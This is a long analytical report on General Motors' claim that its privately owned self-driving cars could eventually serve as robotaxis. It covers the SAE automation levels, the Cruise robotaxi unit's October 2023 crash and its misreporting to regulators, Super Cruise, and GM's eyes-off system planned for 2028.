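# GM's claim that its self-driving personal cars will be able to work as robotaxis

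## What GM said, and what separates an eyes-off car from a robotaxi

General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, is developing a system that will let the owner of a private car look away from the road while the car drives itself. GM calls self-driving technology in privately owned cars "personal autonomy". A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver in the car, and is usually part of a fleet run by one company. GM was also in the robotaxi business, through its subsidiary Cruise, until December 2024. It stopped funding Cruise because of the time and money that growth would take and the strength of the competition, ABC News reported in *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit*.

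In mid-June 2026, GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said that the company's personal cars would eventually be able to work as robotaxis. He reasoned that GM's system will start on highways and spread to other streets until it covers everything that a robotaxi company covers, and that the same cars could then carry paying passengers. How much more GM would have to do beyond covering those roads depends on who makes the car safe when the system fails and who runs the taxi service.

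### The June 2026 interview

Anderson led development of the Model X car and the Autopilot driver-assistance system at Tesla, then co-founded Aurora, a self-driving truck company. He joined GM on 2 June 2025 in a new post overseeing hardware, software and services across its gas and electric cars, according to Axios' *GM poaches Aurora self-driving exec for key product role*.

He made the robotaxi remarks to Business Insider, and The Next Web reported them in *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too*. He said GM breaks driving into pieces and looks for the ones where automation is most useful to a car's owner. Long stretches of highway come first, then arterial roads (the wide through-streets that link highways to neighbourhoods), then city centres. "Ultimately, the two converge," he said of GM's approach and the robotaxi business. "Our operating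 region looks identical to the operating region of a robotaxi company." He then asked, "Why not offer them in a robotaxi-type application as well?"

Anderson said that "if that's where the world goes," GM's cars "will be capable of being robotaxis as well." Business Insider's article, which Self Driving Cars 360 reposted as *GM Killed Cruise, but Don't Count It Out of the Robotaxi Race*, also quotes him as saying, "We'll be ready for it." He forecast a capability and made its use depend on a condition outside GM's control, presumably that robotaxis grow into a large business. Neither account gives a year by which the two operating regions will match.

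Even so, he went further than he had eight months earlier. In October 2025, he saw GM's future in selling autonomous cars for personal use rather than running a robotaxi service, according to Transport Topics' *GM Plans Autonomous SUV for 2028*. The two positions are consistent if someone other than GM runs the taxis, which the phrase "offer them" allows for.

GM does not appear to have announced a robotaxi service, a launch date or a city since June. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Fortune in September that GM runs no bus or taxi fleets, and spoke of "significant differences between robotaxis and personal autonomy" (*GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars*, 2026). Asked when a customer could buy a fully self-driving GM car, she said she was done making predictions, having once predicted 2019. On 21 October GM said it would extend eyes-off driving to its pickup trucks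 and other large SUVs. It gave no timeframe, and Anderson said only that roads other than highways would follow eventually, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). On 2 December, Muller (2026) wrote in *GM's Mary Barra is "not going anywhere"* that GM's autonomy work had shifted to personally owned vehicles.

Anderson was describing where the cars will be able to drive, while Barra was talking about which business GM knows how to run, so their statements do not quite contradict each other.

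### The levels of automation, on one journey

Engineers classify driving automation using a scale in J3016, a standard from SAE International, the professional body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 5, the car can drive itself anywhere that a competent person could. GM's claim concerns Levels 2 to 4.

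GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Suppose a woman in Ann Arbor, Michigan, takes hers to an office in downtown Detroit. She has a mile or two of local streets, then about forty miles of highway, then the city. Halfway there, it starts to snow hard.

With a hands-off system (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed on the highway while she watches the road. *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (Chilton, 2026) lists GM's current system, Super Cruise, at this level, along with Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some press reports put Super Cruise at "Level 2+", which is not an SAE level. Cameras aimed at her face check that she is looking at the road. The car doesn't have to warn her when the snow thickens, because she should already have seen it and is responsible for the car throughout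 the trip.

With an eyes-off system (Level 3), she can answer her email on the highway. The system does all of the driving, including watching the road, but only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Engineers call this the "operational design domain". Suppose heavy snow is outside this car's domain. When the car meets heavy snow, it signals her to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the laptop down, looks up and takes the wheel. She is the fallback, the person or system that must make the car safe when the driving system fails or leaves its domain, so she has to stay awake and in the driver's seat. She must also react to a fault she can plainly feel, such as a broken suspension part, whether or not the car signals her. If the domain covers only highways, she drives to and from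 the highway herself in any weather.

With a driverless system (Level 4), the car provides its own fallback. In the snow, it takes the next exit or pulls onto the shoulder and stops without her help. She could be asleep in the back, or at home with the car empty. The domain still has limits, and the car might not be available on a day with a bad forecast, but a person never has to take over at speed.

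A driverless car that can stop safely may still be unable to finish its trip. Suppose the snow clears and the car reaches a street in Detroit where a fire crew has blocked the lane and is waving traffic across the centre line. The software may find no manoeuvre that its rules allow, so the car waits. Robotaxi companies handle such situations with remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere look through the car's cameras and advise it, for instance by confirming that it may cross the line, while the software continues to steer. An eyes-off car does not need such staff, because its owner is sitting at the wheel.

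A level describes how person and machine divide the driving, and the domain describes where and when that division holds. The two vary independently. A shuttle that runs up and down one street at ten miles an hour, with nobody aboard or elsewhere on call to take over the driving, is Level 4. A car that drives itself on every road in America but may hand control back to its owner at a few seconds' notice is Level 3, and it can't run driverless however many roads it covers, because someone has to be ready to take over.

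### Four steps to a paid ride

Between the cars that GM sells today and a robotaxi lie four steps:

1. From hands-off to eyes-off on highways. The system takes over the watching, and the driver becomes the fallback.
2. From highways to city streets. The domain grows to take in junctions, pedestrians, cyclists, parked vans and everything else that highways mostly keep out.
3. From a driver who can take over to none. The car must reach safety by itself after any failure.
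4. From a driverless car to a paid service. Someone must own, charge, clean, insure and dispatch the cars, obtain the permits and answer the passengers.

Anderson's argument is about the move from highways to city streets. He takes eyes-off highway driving for granted, since GM already plans it for 2028. If his forecast comes true, a GM car will be able to drive wherever a robotaxi can.

A car's operating domain includes conditions such as weather as well as the region, so two companies can cover the same streets while one company's cars stop working in heavy rain. Gaps also matter much less to an owner than to a taxi company. An owner whose car cannot manage an awkward junction can drive for a minute and then go back to her email. A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so the system must handle the whole route, from kerb to kerb, or the company cannot sell the ride.

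Without a driver, the system has to meet a higher standard. Take a hypothetical system that needs a person to take over once every 1,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would get one request a month and might think the system excellent. A fleet of 1,000 taxis using the same system, each driving 150 miles a day, would face 150 of these situations daily with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff could help cars that had already stopped, but they could do little for one that needed a driver within seconds at 60 miles an hour.

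GM does want to get rid of the driver, for reasons unrelated to taxis. When it gave up on Cruise, Barra told analysts that the main goal was to move personal vehicles from Level 3 to Level 4, The Autopian reported. At an internal meeting in August 2025, Anderson said eyes-off driving with a human inside would come first, and eventually cars with no one behind the wheel, according to CBT News. In October 2026, GM spoke of its hope of sending cars out alone on errands, and Chilton gave the example of fetching a forgotten carton of milk. A car that could do this would already be Level 4, and would drive itself just as a robotaxi does between passengers. But GM has set no date for the errands, and Anderson's June argument is only about covering more roads, which does not make a car able to operate without its driver.

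GM's one existing asset for the business of carrying passengers is OnStar, its subscription service for connected cars, which is almost thirty years old. Anderson said in an interview published on GM's own site that it had built up infrastructure for data processing and "fleet management at scale". That would help a company keep track of taxis, but dispatching and cleaning them would take much more, and Barra's remarks in September suggest that GM has little wish to do either.

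### The case that the taxi option comes cheap

Anderson's position is most persuasive on money. A robotaxi company has to pay for software, cars and staff for years before fares cover the bill, and GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise this way. In a personal car, each new type of road is a feature that owners can use, and pay for, as soon as it works. GM could justify the work on highways, and then on arterial roads, without any taxi passengers. By the time its cars could drive across a city, their buyers would have covered most of the development cost. GM could then decide whether to enter the robotaxi market. On this view, "if that's where the world goes" is a sensible thing for a carmaker to say, because it keeps the option open at little cost.

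There is some evidence for the first part of this. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) quotes Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, who calls eyes-off driving the turning point at which buyers become more willing to pay, because it gives them back some of their time. Software services can also earn margins of 30% to 40%, compared with around 10% on the sale of a vehicle, according to figures from the consultancy PwC in the Reuters report. Super Cruise, which requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road, already brings in money, and GM expects about $400 million from it in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving for Some Best-Selling Full-Size SUVs* (2026). Scale helps too, because costs spread over millions of vehicles are small for each one. *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026), by GM's head of autonomy,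 contrasts the attention that robotaxis get with GM's aim of putting one common architecture into millions of gas and electric vehicles.

Driverless errands make the argument even stronger. If owners will pay for a car that can go out alone, they will also fund the work of removing the driver, and someone else will only have to fund the taxi service.

The claim that every new road type pays for itself is most doubtful for city streets, which a robotaxi cannot do without. Anderson's method is to begin where automation is most useful to owners, and he puts city streets last, which implies that they are worth less to owners. They are also among the hardest roads to automate. The claim may still hold, since plenty of people spend more of their week in city traffic than on open highway and would be glad to have that time back. But nobody has yet shown what they would pay, and GM has published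 no revenue forecast even for the highway version. Claims Journal also reported that some industry executives think passing control back and forth between car and driver raises hard questions of safety and liability, and might not interest enough buyers.

A robotaxi also needs more equipment, which adds cost. A car that has to reach safety with nobody aboard needs backup steering, braking and computing that can bring it to a stop, while an eyes-off car needs backups that last only until its driver takes over. If GM installs the fuller set in every car, owners who never want to send theirs out empty will pay for it too. If GM installs it in only some, most of the cars already on the road when a taxi market appears will lack the equipment to work as taxis.

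## Cruise: the robotaxi company GM owned and closed

Cruise carried paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars from June 2022 until October 2023, and it never sold a car to the public. It had to make a car safe without a driver and run a taxi service, the two problems that Anderson's argument leaves out. Its record is the best evidence of how GM handles them.

### The purchase and the forecast

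In March 2016, GM (2016) announced that it was buying Cruise Automation, a three-year-old San Francisco startup, for its software talent and speed of development. GM did not disclose the price, but Fortune's *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion* (2016) put it at "north of $1 billion", although investors had recently valued Cruise at only about $90 million. The companies first discussed an investment, then agreed on a full purchase in under six weeks. That July, GM's finance chief said the company had paid out only $581 million in cash and stock. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, attributed the difference to GM's narrow way of describing the deal's value. GM later put more than $10 billion into Cruise, far more than either figure for the purchase.

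Cruise opened a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging fares in June 2022. It then obtained permits for Phoenix and explored expanding to Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai. These dates come from an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator of paid rides.

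In 2021 GM forecast that its total annual revenue would roughly double by 2030, to between $275 billion and $315 billion. Muller writes that GM expected $50 billion of that to come from Cruise, $90 billion from electric vehicles, $20 billion to $25 billion from software and services, and $10 billion from BrightDrop, its electric delivery van business. GM also aimed for $1 billion a year from Cruise by 2025, according to ABC News. Barra repeated the $50 billion forecast in June 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

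If a ride cost $20, Cruise would have needed 2.5 billion rides a year, or almost seven million a day, to bring in $50 billion annually. If each car gave twenty rides a day, that would have taken about 340,000 cars. Cruise's November 2023 recall of its driverless software covered 950 cars.

The service was already drawing complaints. From the summer of 2022, people in San Francisco reported stranded cars, erratic driving and interference with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car collided with a city bus, and Cruise issued an earlier recall, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator.)

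### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to establish the technical causes of the crash that ended its service, and published a redacted version of the analysis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2024) criticised the heavy redaction and pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent also depended on Cruise for its data. Still, its second-by-second account is based on the car's video and sensor logs, and federal regulators and prosecutors later described the same sequence of events.

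At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. The light turned green and both drove across. On the far side, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

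Up to that moment, the Cruise software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it planned the Cruise car's own path without accounting for where a collision might throw either of them. The woman went over the Nissan's hood and onto its roof, then landed face down in the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car was then 21.5 feet from the point where it would hit her, and it got there 0.78 seconds later. The software had tracked her only intermittently after the first impact, and the car began to brake and steer right only a quarter of a second before contact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

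Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only if it had commanded braking by the moment she landed. Braking later than that, but sooner than the car did, might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much. It considered the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane a contributing factor.

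The car's next action is harder to excuse. Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision, including an emergency stop after a severe one and pulling over out of traffic after a milder one. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore calculated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact, and selected the pull-over response.

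Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the woman about 20 feet.

A camera on the car's left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car made its final stop almost nine seconds after hitting her, and only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered the response for a mechanical fault. Exponent's comparison with a human driver is much less favorable to Cruise here, because an alert person would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without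 finding out what.

An owner at the wheel of an eyes-off car would have felt the bump and braked. In the Cruise car, the software had to respond, and it responded badly. Cruise's remote assistance staff could not correct the mistake. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator described seeing and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was "already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator, but if the notes are right, the staff were watching and had no time to help.

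Cruise remedied the fault with a software update, and stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. Without the fix, Cruise estimated, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Such a collision would be very rare for one owner driving 12,000 miles a year, but a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about ten weeks and 100 million in under two years.

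NHTSA never settled whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. It opened an investigation two weeks after the crash and closed it in January 2025 because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had gone out of business. NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of them were collisions, three with injuries, and in all five the Cruise car took action to avoid the person.

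### What Cruise told the regulators

The software fault might have cost Cruise a recall and some months of bad press. How the company described the crash did more damage.

An engineer posted on Cruise's internal chat at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees had this information before the company met with officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and not bring up the dragging unless asked. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. But Cruise employees said that San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with them.

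At the NHTSA meeting, the video cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent the agency the complete video that afternoon. But its written report, which had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", left out the dragging, and so did the follow-up report about a week later. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, a month after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The paralegal who drafted the first report told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging at the time.

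Accounts conflict over what Cruise told the state agencies. A staff member at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) said in a sworn declaration that a Cruise representative told her the car had stopped immediately, and did not show or offer her any video (CPUC, 2023). Cruise employees said they had offered the video and the CPUC had declined it. A CPUC analyst declared that the video arrived on 19 October, after she had sent Cruise a formal request for data (Dilgassa, 2023). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's forensic review could not determine which video the company had shown the DMV. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman, and Cruise did not correct the impression this left.

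Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM, said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge partly to end the case, but on the written report at least, the admission has to count for more than the finding of a firm the companies had hired.

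The California DMV acted first, on 24 October 2023, by suspending Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It did so because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can intervene. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned, and in December Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

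The later fines were small. The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. NHTSA's civil penalty was $1.5 million. The criminal fine was $500,000, under an agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms within three years. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 By CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

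The three fines total about $2.1 million. GM's finance chief told analysts that Cruise was spending around $2 billion a year when GM closed it, S&P Global reported, so the fines equalled roughly nine hours of spending. The lost time cost far more, because Cruise never reopened its driverless service and GM paid for another year of development with no fares coming in.

### Why GM gave up

Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), and by late 2024 it was testing in Houston and other cities. GM had said it still meant to relaunch the service (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*), but on 10 December it stopped funding Cruise.

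GM (2024) gave two reasons for ending its robotaxi work: the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Barra also told analysts that a robotaxi business takes "quite a bit of capital" to deploy, maintain and grow, and "is not General Motors' core business", according to Axios' *Why GM scrapped its $50 billion robotaxi dream*. With its annual results, GM (2025) reported about $500 million in charges that quarter from ending the work.

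All three are business reasons. GM kept "fully autonomous personal vehicles" as its goal in the announcement and did not say that driverless cars could not be made to work. The crash and its handling still mattered, because they used up a year in which Cruise might have earned fares and competitors could move ahead. But GM stood by Cruise through the suspension, the recall and the criminal case, and left only when it considered the cost of expanding the service.

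Vogt wrote on X that GM were "a bunch of dummies" for closing Cruise. He and others who believe GM quit too early have a reasonable case. Cruise had driven without anyone at the wheel in one of America's more difficult cities, which few companies had done. It had a software fix for the fault that hurt the woman, and it had replaced the executives responsible for dealing with regulators. The $10 billion was already spent, so only future costs should have counted. GM also gave up its place in the market at a time when it had fewer rivals.

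Cruise still faced very large costs. It had no driverless service, no permit to restart one in San Francisco, and a revenue target that called for hundreds of thousands of cars. Axios added that higher interest rates had made such long-term bets less attractive, and that GM was struggling in China while trying to make its electric cars profitable. A company that could borrow more cheaply and had fewer other problems might sensibly have carried on. GM's decision to stop looks defensible, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing how much more money Cruise would have needed before it made a profit.

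Barra's reasons also apply to Anderson's forecast. Unlike in Cruise's model, private buyers could cover much of the capital cost by paying for the cars, but they would not pay for depots, cleaners or remote assistance staff.

### What GM kept

GM kept Cruise's software, driving data and simulation tools, and merged Cruise's technical teams into its own. By June 2026 it had reportedly rehired roughly 100 former Cruise employees. GM now draws on all of this for Super Cruise and the eyes-off system it plans for 2028. It should help most on city streets, where Cruise drove and Super Cruise has been used much less. It may also help GM eventually remove the driver, since Cruise's engineers have seen how a car can fail with nobody aboard to correct it.

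The taxi operation is gone, and if GM or a partner ever applies to carry passengers again, the regulators will remember Cruise.

In December 2026, Barra told Muller that her changes of strategy on electric cars, autonomy and software were adjustments of "10 degrees this way, 10 degrees that way." "I don't think any of them are 180 degrees," she said. That is a fair description of the engineering, since GM is still trying to build a car that drives itself, partly with the same code and some of the same people. It is an odd description of the business, where a forecast of $50 billion a year fell to zero. Barra had been plainer the day after GM closed Cruise, when she told Axios, "We're taking a different path."

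## Super Cruise and the eyes-off system GM plans for 2028

GM has sold Super Cruise, its hands-off system, since 2017. The eyes-off system it plans for 2028 will have more sensors, a much more powerful computer, and backups for the steering and brakes. GM still describes Super Cruise as the foundation for the new system, and argues that the miles its customers have driven give GM an advantage over a company with a small fleet.

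### How Super Cruise drives

Suppose the woman who commutes from Ann Arbor to Detroit has Super Cruise today. She drives to the highway herself and then switches the system on. The car uses GPS to locate itself on a detailed stored map. Its cameras detect lane markings and other vehicles, and its radar measures how far away those vehicles are and how fast the gaps are closing. The map shows what the sensors can't detect yet, such as a bend hidden by the truck in front. The software uses this information to steer and control the speed. It can also change lanes, and if she has set a route, it moves into the correct lane for her exit.

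GM used lidar to make the map for Super Cruise, but the cars themselves don't carry lidar. Electronic Design's *GM Advances on Tap* lists lidar map data among the inputs Super Cruise uses to steer, and Chilton lists the car's own sensors as cameras and radar. In *GM's path to full autonomy*, Ali (2025), a GM product manager who used to run simulation and testing at Cruise, includes lidar among the system's sensors, presumably referring to the map data.

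The car uses a camera and eye-tracking software to watch the driver, and alerts her if she looks away for more than a moment, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025).

Super Cruise works only on mapped roads, which totaled more than 600,000 miles in North America in October 2025. Ford's BlueCruise covers about 130,000 miles, according to St. John and Householder. GM's network includes many ordinary roads, since the United States has fewer than 100,000 miles of limited-access highway, which has ramps instead of junctions. But the country has about four million miles of public road, and a robotaxi would probably spend most of its day on streets that Super Cruise doesn't cover.

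GM's totals for Super Cruise changed quickly, so each is given here with its date. Ali reported 545 million hands-free miles on 9 October 2025, and GM (2025) reported more than 700 million on 22 October. Customers can't have driven the extra 155 million miles in thirteen days, so the lower figure must have been out of date. In March 2026, Haq reported more than 800 million miles and nearly 700,000 cars. By October 2026, the total was 1.2 billion miles.

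If the last two totals are comparable, owners drove about 400 million hands-free miles in seven months. For 700,000 cars, that is about 80 miles a month each, or 8% of the driving of someone who covers 12,000 miles a year. The true average was probably lower, because GM kept adding cars. Haq writes that hundreds of thousands of customers use the system regularly, often twice a day on their commute, so many of the others presumably rarely use it.

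The $400 million that GM expects from Super Cruise in 2026 is less than $600 for each of those cars. EconoTimes reported that Super Cruise revenue in the third quarter was about 60% higher than a year earlier. Buyers are helping to pay for GM's self-driving work, as Anderson's argument requires, but $400 million is only a fifth of what Cruise was spending each year when GM closed it, and GM also has to pay for running Super Cruise out of that money.

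### The eyes-off car's sensors, computer and backups

GM announced the eyes-off system in October 2025 at GM Forward, its New York technology event, and gave more details at the 2026 event. The Escalade IQ will carry lidar as well as cameras and radar, because each sensor has different weaknesses. Cameras capture colour, lettering and brake lights, but software has to estimate distances from their images, which glare or darkness can spoil. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works well in fog, but its picture is coarse. Lidar gives a detailed three-dimensional picture by day or night, but it costs more, and heavy rain or snow can scatter its pulses. If low sun hides a stopped truck from the cameras, the radar and lidar should still detect it.

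The software then has to combine the readings, a step engineers call sensor fusion. This can go badly wrong, as in Cruise's October 2023 crash, when the car drove on even though one camera had the injured woman's legs in view throughout.

Turquoise lights across the dashboard will signal when the system is driving and the owner may look away. GM also wants turquoise lights on the door mirrors to warn other drivers that the car is driving itself, but some states don't currently allow them, according to Chilton.

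GM will also change the car's computer. *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future* (Feder, 2026) reports that a modern car can have 80 to 100 or more separate control units. GM will replace dozens of them with one liquid-cooled central computer that uses processors such as NVIDIA's Thor. Sensors and motors around the car will connect to three hubs, which GM calls aggregators. An aggregator converts a sensor's signal into a common format, sends it to the central computer, and passes the computer's command to the right part, such as a brake. It makes no decisions. GM (2025) says the new design will increase computing power for AI by up to 35 times.

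The main benefit for Anderson's forecast is that GM can improve the driving software after selling the car. The software does not depend on a particular make of camera or brake, so GM can use it in both gas and electric vehicles and update it over the air. An update might let an Escalade that drives itself only on highways in 2028 do so on city streets some years later, if its original sensors and computer are good enough. GM doesn't appear to have promised buyers this.

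An eyes-off car needs backup systems because its driver needs time to react if a part fails. At 70 mph, the car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds, and it must be able to steer and brake throughout. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that Mandi Damman, an executive chief engineer at GM, said the Escalade IQ test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and 12-volt power.

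Her list, as Walford reports it, does not include a second computer. GM says the central computer makes all the decisions in the new design, so something else has to stop the car if that computer fails. GM may well have included a backup, since even an eyes-off car could not safely lose its only computer at highway speed. But a car with nobody aboard would depend on the backup completely, and GM has said little about it.

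### Anderson's objection to "Level 3"

Most reports call the 2028 system Level 3, including Chilton's article on the October 2026 event. Anderson rejected the label there, saying, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." In his view, the SAE levels look like a continuous range, but there is a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that do not. He said GM intends to skip that gap.

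If he meant this literally, it supplies the most important thing missing from his June forecast. The car would have to get itself to safety on the highway even if its owner had fallen asleep, so GM would have removed the need for a driver on highways before it moved on to city streets. If GM required the car to meet the same standard on each new road, the car could drive there empty. Once its cars covered the same streets as a robotaxi company's, GM would be very close to having a robotaxi.

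But his description of the system does not quite commit GM to that. Walford reports that he promised a car that operates safely without continuous supervision, and in March GM (2026) described a system "not dependent on continuous driver vigilance for safety". A Level 3 car fits both descriptions, because its driver only needs to take over when the car alerts her.

GM is preparing for moments when the driver has to take over from the eyes-off system. St. John and Householder report that hundreds of volunteers at its technical centre in Warren, Michigan, have sat in real GM cars inside a simulator that surrounds them with a computer-generated road. GM tracks their eye movements, heart rate and sweating. It has some of them play Candy Crush, which its researchers find very absorbing, then interrupts the game and measures how many seconds they need to take full control. Maureen August, a senior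 manager in GM's research arm, said the company wants to alert drivers early enough for them to take over "if needed". It also wants them not to intervene when the car can handle the situation.

GM would have reason to run these tests on a car capable of driving without a human too, because the owner would still have to take the wheel where the highway ends. The car's automation level depends on whether GM guarantees that it will reach safety if the owner doesn't respond. GM does not appear to have made that commitment for the Escalade IQ, and until it does, it is safer to assume that the system it sells in 2028 will be Level 3.

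### Training, simulation and road tests

GM trains its driving software on recordings from cars that people drive. Hundreds of data-collection vehicles carry the sensors and computers that GM intends to put into production, and by March 2026 they had covered more than a million miles in 34 states. They record, for example, how shadows fall across lane markings at different times of day, how rain affects sensor readings, and how drivers get through construction zones. GM also has data from Cruise's five million driverless miles.

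The situations that cause crashes are rare in ordinary driving, and GM can't safely stage most of them on a test track, so it creates them in a simulator it took over from Cruise. Engineers can replay a real event, change it, or invent a new one. Ali describes a highway scene in which a motorcyclist rides up between the lanes from behind. GM based the scene on a real event and added fog to make it harder.

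The simulation is "closed-loop", meaning that other road users react to what the software does. In a replayed recording, the motorcyclist would follow the same path even if the software braked early and the car was now in his way. In a closed-loop simulation he can brake or swerve, so engineers can see the consequences of the software's decision. When the software fails, GM reruns the scene in as many variations as it can generate, and keeps using them to check later versions of the software.

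Every day, GM simulates about 100 years of human driving. If a year means 12,000 miles, that is 1.2 million miles, roughly the total the data-collection cars had driven by March. The simulated miles can also be far harder than average driving. But they are useful only if the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones, and Haq acknowledges that no simulator reproduces the full complexity of real driving. Cruise was already using this kind of simulation when its car responded badly to a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Either nobody had tested a similar enough case, or the tests had not exposed the fault.

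In the week of 23 March 2026, GM began letting the new software drive on limited-access highways in California and Michigan, with a trained driver at the wheel who can take over. It planned to have more than 200 development vehicles in traffic, some driving themselves under supervision and some driven by hand. In October, Barra said that test vehicles had covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months, according to Walford. That is plausible, since it works out to about 100 miles a day for each of 200 vehicles. GM doesn't appear to have said how many of those miles the software drove, or how often the test drivers had to intervene, which would be the best early sign of how close the system is to working without supervision.

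### The order of release

GM has dated only the first of the stages it has described:

| Stage | Where the car drives itself | Who is in the car | GM's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalade IQ | Highways | The owner | 2028 |
| Pickups, SUVs and crossovers | Highways at first | The owner | None |
| "Driveway-to-driveway" | The whole trip | The owner | None |
| Errands ("Mission Mode") | The whole trip | Nobody | None |

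GM may not complete these stages strictly in order. Feder (2026), in *GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once*, mentions the expansion to more roads before the one to trucks, while Walford puts trucks first.

The launch will be narrow because the system will debut on the Escalade IQ, an expensive SUV that sells in small numbers. The 2028 date depends on development and validation going to plan. Reports in 2025 said the system would work only on highways within GM's 600,000-mile mapped network, and a person would still have to handle off-ramps and complicated city driving. GM is testing only on limited-access highways, so the first version may cover much less than the whole map. State law will restrict it further. Telemetry analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that carmakers are seeking approval state by state, and that "it remains to be seen" where GM can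 offer the system in 2028.

GM has said it will "quickly roll out this platform" to its best-selling gas-powered SUVs and trucks, its three-row crossovers and its next electric cars. Chilton takes this to mean eyes-off driving, but EconoTimes treats the rollouts of the central computer and eyes-off driving as separate plans. Anderson told the October audience that eyes-off driving would come to light-duty pickups and crossovers, but new pickups could still get the computer well before they get eyes-off driving.

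Driveway-to-driveway driving would take the Ann Arbor commuter from her house to her office. It would extend GM's automated driving to city streets, the expansion Anderson described in June. But she could still be in the driver's seat, ready to take over at a difficult junction.

In Mission Mode, the car travels without a driver. An owner might send it to collect groceries. It would have to leave the driveway, cross a few neighbourhoods, find its way around a crowded supermarket car park, wait while someone loads the bags, and come home. If a sensor fails on the way, the car has to deal with it alone, so GM must make the car safe without a driver before it can offer even short errands. Haq describes a more limited goal of cars acting for their owners "in certain environments", which could mean a few well-mapped suburbs.

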